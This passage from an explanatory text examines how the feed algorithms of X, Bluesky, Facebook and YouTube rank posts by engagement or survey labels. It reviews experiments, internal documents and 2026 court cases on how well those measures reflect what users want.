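Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the recent political tweets. Those choices were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, users felt worse about the opposing political group (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD).

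The algorithm's tweets made participants feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the rise in happiness, but they had also expected the other three emotions to fall. They reasoned that platforms choose algorithms that bring users back, and that pleasant feelings would bring them back.

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Judged by time spent, the algorithm was a clear improvement, but by users' own answers it was almost no better overall and worse for political tweets. Ranking by engagement goes wrong when, as here, the gap between engagement and users' judgements is larger for one kind of item than for another.

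The recent tweets were a fairly demanding comparison because they came from accounts users had chosen. A random selection from the whole platform would have been much easier to beat. This helps explain why the gain was only 0.06 SD, which looks small for a system with so much data about its users.

The survey question is better evidence of what users want than a reply is, but it doesn't measure benefit. Someone may want to see reports about a war even though the reports are upsetting, so a rise in anger alone doesn't show that the algorithm chose badly. The evidence is stronger for political tweets because participants felt angrier and were also less likely to want similar tweets.

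The main results don't seem to be due to chance. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and planned tests in advance, and every significant result stayed significant after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its labels gave similar results to the readers' ratings.

The sample is a greater limitation. Participants came from a website for paid online work and had to install an extension. Compared with Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, more were aged 18 to 34 (53% against 33%) and more were Democrats (56% against 43%). The political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that left-leaning users didn't feel significantly better about their own side. Participants also had to rate every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past.

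### A feed ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that used these answers instead of predicted engagement. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". For each person, they chose the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 that person had rated, breaking ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile between political groups because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the proportion of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

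The simulated feed gave people more of what they said they wanted and was more pleasant than Twitter's selection, but readers' feelings about the two political groups didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

Whether this tilt is a fault depends on what the feed is for. If it is meant to show users what they want to see, their preference for their own side is part of that, and a good measure should include it. If it is meant to help citizens understand their opponents, users' answers are a poor proxy too. Improving the survey cannot settle which aim a platform should pursue.

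The tilt is also some evidence that participants weren't just giving respectable answers. People who mainly wanted to appear fair-minded would probably have asked for more from the other side, or for fewer attacks on it.

The result contrasts with the Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, in which users' own ratings favoured their racial group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour other groups they belong to. If so, asking people to reflect can remove some biases and preserve others.

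The simulation used a very small pool of tweets, about half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. Many tweets must therefore have had equal scores, so the feed could be improved in other ways without overriding anyone's answers.

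The simulation is in effect an Oracle Test for a survey label, because the researchers knew each person's answers. A real platform would have to predict those answers for millions of new posts, so it couldn't reproduce the simulated feed exactly.

### Values and replies

Another group later compared X's feed with what users say matters to them in life.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample would represent the country's active X users.

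Participants completed a standard questionnaire that covers 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and their feed of posts from accounts they followed. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They compared these estimates with each user's own ranking of the 19 values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

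| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users think the algorithm promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote those expressing values the users ranked lower (average correlation −0.15). In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

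Users of both parties thought that the algorithm matched their values better than it did, even though they saw the feed regularly.

Posts about obeying rules, security and tradition were the most likely to gain from the ranking, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people were among those that lost. Conservatives tend to place more importance on tradition and security, so this pattern could produce part of the party difference even if the algorithm treats the two groups the same way.

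People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want from a feed. For example, a person who ranks caring first may use X mainly for football scores. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. Participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement feed's order.

Epstein and colleagues think that replies help to explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement events, but they can have a large influence on the ranking. If 100 actions consisted of 7 replies and 93 likes, the replies would earn 7 × 13.5 = 94.5 points under the 2023 weights and the likes 93 × 0.5 = 46.5, so replies would supply two thirds of the total.

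This could create a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends their values, the algorithm learns that they reply to such posts, and it shows them more. Republicans may be less affected because the posts they encounter and reply to are closer to their values.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 replies across both parties. The extension also didn't record some actions that X predicts, such as clicking on a post or lingering on it, and those actions might contribute to the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues say further research needs to test the mechanism causally and with more data.

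They also examined the total likes, reposts and replies each post had received from all X users. Popular posts matched Republicans' values better than Democrats' values. An algorithm that learned mainly from general popularity could therefore serve Democrats worse than Republicans, even if Democrats never replied to posts that annoyed them.

Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes beyond these results in reporting that users engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of recorded engagement. The problem Epstein and colleagues describe is that an uncommon action with a high weight may outweigh common ones that fit people's values better.

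### X's change to the reply prediction

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 by saying it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies in this way, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies were leading to more of it. In July, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends. Bier said this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%.

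This change would reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If X applied the multiplier to the reply term and kept the 2023 weights, the friend's garden photograph would score 0.05 + 15 × 0.0675 = 1.06. The stranger's provocative claim would stay at 0.415.

Bier had access to the company's data, and his statement supports the idea that replies distorted the feed. But he published no figures and didn't explain how X identified ragebait. His account is compatible with the study, because Epstein and colleagues collected their data almost two years before the change.

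X still predicts replies, but gives much more weight to replies to friends. This makes sense if people usually reply to friends because they are interested and to strangers because they are annoyed. The 2020 study of Twitter notifications offers some indirect support, since it estimated that replying to a notification was a strong sign of valuing it. But notifications often concern people the user already interacts with, whereas a feed also contains posts from strangers, so a reply can be good evidence of interest in a notification and poor evidence in a feed. The extra weight would also still promote ragebait posted by a friend.

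*Twitter Thoughts For You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a count from one user's feed after X announced a small change to the visibility of posts. Of the first 300 items, 37% came from accounts the user followed, compared with 27% before. The announced change may not be the one Bier described in August, and a count from one feed can't show how ragebait changed across the platform.

The post also objects more generally to using interactions as a target. Users who know how the algorithm learns have to treat each like as an instruction about what to show them next. They may stop liking a friend's jokes because they don't want to see more jokes, or refuse to correct false claims because they don't want to see more of them. Their likes and replies then reflect their reactions less accurately.

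### Two experiments on X and Bluesky

The studies by Milli and Epstein compared feeds at one point in time. Two experiments published in *Nature* in 2026 randomly assigned people to different feeds for several weeks, so they can show how the feeds affected users.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023. People took part for seven weeks on average, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

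William Brady and colleagues ran the other experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, as described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three rankings:

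- An engagement feed imitated the systems used by platforms such as X and Meta.
- A chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- A "diversified extremity" feed gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The table compares the engagement-based feeds with the chronological ones, except where it mentions the diversified feed. For attitudes, wellbeing and behaviour on X, it shows the effects of turning the algorithm on.

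| | X, Gauthier and colleagues | Bluesky, Brady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Fewer posts from news organisations (11% against 27%), more from political activists (27% against 22%) and more conservative posts (17% against 15%) | About 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80% more after it |
| Attitudes and perceptions | More conservative views on policy and current events (0.12 SD), with no detectable effect on party identification or hostility between parties | Users thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts |
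| Enjoyment and wellbeing | No detectable effect on life satisfaction | After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed |
| Behaviour | More engagement (0.14 SD) and more follows of conservative activists (0.18 SD) | No significant effect on posting, liking or sharing |

People who switched to X's algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

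Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes, and Gauthier and colleagues found a possible reason. Users who had switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and the accounts people follow still affect their chronological feed after they turn the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

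This could also explain why an earlier experiment that turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. But the difference on X could have other explanations. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for the recorded differences didn't change the result, but these people may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish to control what they saw.

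Given the finding about followed accounts, the other studies of X may have underestimated how far the algorithm moves a feed from what people would have chosen without it. Milli and Epstein both used followed accounts as evidence of users' deliberate choices. If the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, part of its effect was also present in the comparison feed.

Seven weeks with a different ranking changed some people's opinions and the accounts they followed, which suggests that a feed can shape its users' interests as well as reflect them. Later engagement would then partly record interests that the feed had helped to create.

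The experiment can't show that predicting engagement caused the conservative tilt, because it tested X's whole system, which had other rules and an owner who could change it at any time. For example, the extra score for paying subscribers might help one side if its supporters were more likely to subscribe. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company.

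Engagement increased without a detectable change in life satisfaction. This is consistent with people using a product more without benefiting from it, but life satisfaction depends on many things besides a social media feed. The experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm, and participants weren't asked whether they enjoyed particular posts.

Ranking can influence hostility between parties, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to change how often X users saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Within a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers changed one kind of content, whereas the algorithm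 Gauthier and colleagues studied changed many things at once. The reranking experiment found no statistically significant effect on standard measures of engagement, which suggests that a platform might be able to show less of this content without losing much engagement, at least in the short term.

The Bluesky experiment has an advantage over studies of X because Brady and colleagues built all three rankings and knew how they differed. But its results come from an imitation of a commercial feed. X has far more data for predicting what each person will do, so its algorithm could have stronger effects.

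Surprisingly, a feed designed to increase engagement didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The imitation may have predicted engagement poorly, or the effect may have been too small to detect with 2,000 people. Users might also have read for longer without taking any of these actions. The feed changed what people saw and what they believed about others more clearly than what they did. A company that tested it only by counting likes and shares could have concluded it had little effect.

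The enjoyment results are closer to users' own judgements. The diversified feed used no survey answers about individual posts, but it still scored higher than the engagement feed on reported enjoyment after the election. Brady argues that this contradicts the common assumption that reducing toxic content makes a platform less enjoyable. The difference may depend on the setting. Bluesky's users lean left and many had probably just seen their candidate lose, so they may have been less interested than usual in angry political posts in those weeks.

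## Facebook: comments and reactions as a label for meaningful contact

In January 2018 Facebook began changing its News Feed ranking to favour posts shared by friends and family and show fewer from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and had to choose recorded actions to represent it. Internal documents published in 2021 contain staff assessments of that choice.

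### From well-being to comments

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change by referring in general terms to research on well-being. He said passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was not as good for people as interacting with others.

Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and rank those posts higher. His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

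Even if the research was right, it was about contact between people. A comment is good evidence of contact when one friend answers another, but people also comment when they quarrel with strangers under a news article.

Facebook measured its success with a point system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

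| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the interaction was between friends, members of a group or strangers. These could make the label a better proxy for meaningful contact, but the published description doesn't give their values.

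One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would earn 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes.

Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

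Facebook gave up some of one kind of engagement to get more of another. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and Fortune (2018) reported at the end of January that changes to the feed had reduced time spent by roughly 5%. Tests that August showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

### Complaints from users, publishers and parties

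In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. The change had some benefits. One memo reported that content from close connections was more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances, and that users found it more meaningful. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the documents show that the drawbacks of giving weight to reshares and comments outweighed those benefits. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

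BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a Facebook official that autumn to say that MSI ranking wasn't rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions. His staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while their articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti had an interest in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But some of his complaints were about posts that had succeeded, including BuzzFeed's own post about white people, and Facebook's data scientists took his email seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

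Political parties described a similar pressure. Two Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report from April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has chosen to attack its rivals has a reason to blame an algorithm. Still, the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and their explanation fits the point system. The outside evidence is weaker. Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period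 began before the ranking change, and the Catalan dispute alone could explain the rise.

The complaints suggest a failure of consequential validity, as do the vaguer headlines that editors write to win clicks. Once publishers and political parties write posts to provoke comments, a comment may be weaker evidence of meaningful contact than it was when Facebook chose it as a label.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had an "integrity team" to limit the damage.

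### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Its engineers reasoned that choosing one took slightly more effort than clicking like and showed that the post had made a stronger impression. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the internal documents to trace how much weight the ranking gave each reaction.

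| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | Love and sad: 2 |

People can use the angry reaction to sympathize with a friend who has been treated unfairly or to express dislike of a post. Zuckerberg once told a user to press it to show dislike, although that would lead Facebook to show more posts of that kind.

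A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight that year, but at the last minute managers dropped a plan to cut it worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

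The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a reasonable defence of the original weights. It argued that the reactions people choose less often are a stronger sign of interest than the default like, and noted that people used love 25 to 30 times as often as angry. In one week people gave 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, the loves would be worth 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2.1 billion, less than 2% of the total for the three.

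So anger probably didn't dominate the whole feed. But Facebook ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of posts. 1,000 angry reactions raised a post's ranking score as much as 5,000 likes.

Further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook made other adjustments around the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that the company had gained little from treating anger as a sign of interest.

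Staff disagreed about whether anger was a bad sign. One called it a "core human emotion", and another thought posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Better data could show what an angry reaction usually means, but Facebook would still have to decide how much political anger a feed should contain.

### Fixes that had to pass an engagement test

One proposed fix concerned "downstream MSI", Facebook's estimate of how many comments and shares a post would collect as people passed it along a chain of reshares. Facebook included this estimate when it ranked posts for a user, so a post could rank highly because other people were likely to comment on it or share it, even if the user had little interest in it.

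In early tests, reducing this term for posts about politics and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This condition used the proxy label to judge a correction to that same label. If some comments and reshares were poor evidence of meaningful contact, an effective correction would probably reduce MSI, and that drop would count against the correction.

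In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

Facebook also tried to demote posts it considered harmful by reducing their scores, but this could fail because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, which still puts the post at the top of the feed.

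### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried a survey label. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported on several experiments, known internally as "P(Bad for the World)", whose results staff shared in November 2020. The company had asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

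The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and then tested two ways of using it:

- A strong demotion made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often.
- A weaker demotion, applied to a larger set of posts, left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent.

Facebook approved the weaker version. According to an internal summary, the strong version's results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions" ("sessions" is the company's term for visits). A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no decision-making authority.

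The fall in visits is hard to interpret. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and co-authors, people open a product when they expect the average visit to be worth their time, so fewer visits would mean they valued the calmer feed less. But people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, and a feed with fewer provocative posts may give them less reason to check for replies. Facebook could have asked people in the test whether they were more satisfied with the new feed, but the published account mentions no such question.

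Thinking a post is "bad for the world" is also different from not wanting to see it. A person might think a politician's speech is bad for the world and still want to know about it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that reach and public benefit can diverge, but weaker evidence that Facebook was showing people posts they didn't want.

### The 2020 election experiment

The largest Facebook test of whether engagement ranking causes political hostility found little evidence that it does, although the internal documents might suggest otherwise. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and also covered Instagram.

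Participants had responded to invitations at the top of their feeds, according to a primer published by Tech Policy Press. The researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation on issues and in people's feelings about the other party. They also expected it to reduce political participation and knowledge of the campaign.

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. But the feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, the difference between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. The Niskanen Center, in a podcast with Guess, summarised the wider finding as no change in political attitudes.

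Two related experiments from the same election also changed what people saw, with no detectable effect on their attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, who saw less uncivil language but showed no detectable change on any of eight attitude measures. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in the feed by about 70% and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

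These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months of Facebook's ranking made individual users noticeably more hostile to political opponents. They have less bearing on whether comments and reactions were a good label for meaningful contact, because a feed can show people posts they don't value without changing their politics.

The use of a chronological feed as the comparison also limits what the experiment can establish about the label. Publishers and groups produce their posts for a ranked feed, and a chronological feed does nothing to limit the accounts that post most. For this reason, a commentator in Tech Policy Press argued that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative. An experiment that tested the choice of label would compare two ranked feeds that used the same data to predict different outcomes.

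The experiment couldn't test the complaints from Poland and Spain either. Milli and colleagues point out that it didn't cover how ranking changes what people produce. If a party writes harsher posts to suit the algorithm, people with a chronological feed receive those posts too. The study also began the month Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, so it couldn't measure the effect of the earlier weights.

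### The dispute over emergency measures

The ranked feed changed while Guess and colleagues were studying it. After the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's private quality scores for news publishers. Large news organisations such as CNN became more visible, and highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

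Facebook introduced 63 of these "break-glass" measures during the experiment, and the 2023 paper didn't report them. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the break-glass measures.

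For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 59.1. To estimate roughly how much the emergency measures could matter, suppose they caused the full 24% reduction and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8 units, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41%.

The real figure could be higher or lower. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and the drop Bagchi and colleagues measured began only on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. A surge of false election stories could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Outsiders can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low, because the public doesn't know when most of the measures started or what each one did.

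The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that other results might not recur under ordinary ranking either, but they didn't measure attitudes. Their analysis also supports the more hopeful conclusion that a company can substantially reduce misinformation by changing its ranking.

### Trials in 2026

Courts heard new evidence about Meta's internal measures in 2026. Two cases reached jury verdicts, both in March:

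- In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta was harmful to children's mental health and had violated the state's consumer protection law, as Lee (2026) reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. In August a judge ordered the company to pay $567 million to address teenagers' mental health, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- In Los Angeles, in a private lawsuit, jurors found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

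Neither verdict settles how well engagement measures what users want. The evidence most relevant to that question came from company documents and witnesses.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer showed an email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) dates the email to 2015 and describes a target for the following year, while Good Morning America (2026) dates it to 2016 and describes a target over three years. Zuckerberg testified that the company no longer had such goals. He also said people want to use Instagram more because it is valuable, an argument from revealed preference.

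He gave a similar account in a deposition that New Mexico's jurors watched, reported by Lee (2026) in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*. He said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", but the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. The internal documents on the 2018 change are consistent with this, but they also show that the replacement, MSI, consisted of comments, reactions and reshares, so the company was still targeting engagement after it dropped the time target.

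In Tennessee's case against Meta, a former advertising executive testified that maximising users' time was vital to growth (Hughes, 2026, *For Meta, signing up teens was vital, former executive tells Tennessee court*). An executive testifying for Meta said that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent because that would make its advertisements less lucrative (MLex, 2026). Both could be right, because a business can depend on people's time without making it the target of its ranking formula. The second witness's reason concerns revenue, and doesn't establish that Instagram's chosen target represents what users want.

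In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had helped run surveys of teenagers on Instagram, testified that Meta used MSI and daily active users to decide how to reward employees. Meta denied the states' allegations and argued that his opinions went beyond the scope of his work, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). If Béjar is right, staff had a personal incentive to favor changes that raised MSI, whether or not the extra interactions were meaningful.

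The trials also drew attention to surveys that measured users' experiences directly. Béjar showed New Mexico's jurors results from a 2021 survey of nearly 238,000 people. Among users aged 13 to 15, about a third had witnessed bullying, one in ten had experienced it and one in five had seen sexual images, according to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility. In Oakland, Béjar testified that internal studies had found harmful experiences were far more common than Meta publicly acknowledged, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

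People can misremember what happened or misunderstand a survey question, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an engagement log would not record most of these experiences as bad. A teenager who watches a cruel video to the end, or replies to defend a friend, produces the same kinds of data as one who is enjoying the app.

The Oakland jury never reached a verdict. On 26 August the states announced a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion, which still needed the court's approval. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use and the option of a feed that isn't personalised, in the spirit of California's SB 976. Meta would also have to stop showing minors how many likes and reactions a post has received.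 The announced terms don't restrict which actions Meta may predict when it ranks a personalised feed.

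## YouTube and others: replacing behaviour with survey answers

YouTube first recommended videos by clicks, then by watch time, and later also by how it expected viewers to rate what they had watched. Other companies have begun to train models on survey answers too. A *survey label* is a training label taken from people's answers to a question instead of their behaviour. Survey labels can narrow the measurement gap, but there are few answers, so a model has to predict the rest.

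### YouTube's changes of label

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, recounts the history of its labels. YouTube at first showed everyone the most popular videos, but few people watched them. It then personalised its suggestions and relied on clicks. Goodrow describes a tennis fan who clicks on a video that seems to offer footage of a Wimbledon match, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another video and finds the same thing. A click label counts in favour of both videos, even though neither had the footage the fan wanted.

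YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (6 September 2012) that its suggestions now favoured videos that increased the total time a person spent watching, including time spent on later videos. It had changed the suggestions in March, and it extended the approach to search in October, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012).

Views, YouTube's old measure, immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose and, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, kept growing by 50% a year. YouTube accepted the drop in views, whereas Facebook's managers later refused to launch a correction that would noticeably reduce comments and shares.

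YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were "happier with the content", and noted that it also gave video makers more opportunities to earn money. But the increase was weak evidence about happiness, because the system was designed to increase watch time. Goodrow later wrote that not all watch time is equal. He had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

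A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Goodrow's post describes a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as valued only if they give it four or five.

The three labels can each favour a different video. The table shows invented figures for 100 people who see each suggestion.

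| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Viewers who would give 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "match highlights" | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Late-night compilation | 15 | 12 | 180 | 30% | 54 |
| Cookery tutorial | 10 | 9 | 90 | 80% | 72 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, ranking by watch time puts the compilation first, and ranking by valued watch time puts the tutorial first. But valued watch time still favours longer videos. If 20 people clicked on a two-minute recipe tip and all gave it five stars, it would get only 40 valued minutes, fewer than the compilation got even though most of its viewers rated it poorly. YouTube hasn't published how it combines ratings with time, so its ranking may avoid this problem.

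Goodrow also pointed out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube doesn't want to recommend. Satisfaction is a poor proxy for accuracy, so the company uses separate models, trained on the judgements of human evaluators, to promote authoritative news and demote "borderline" videos that come close to breaking its rules. After YouTube began demoting them in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

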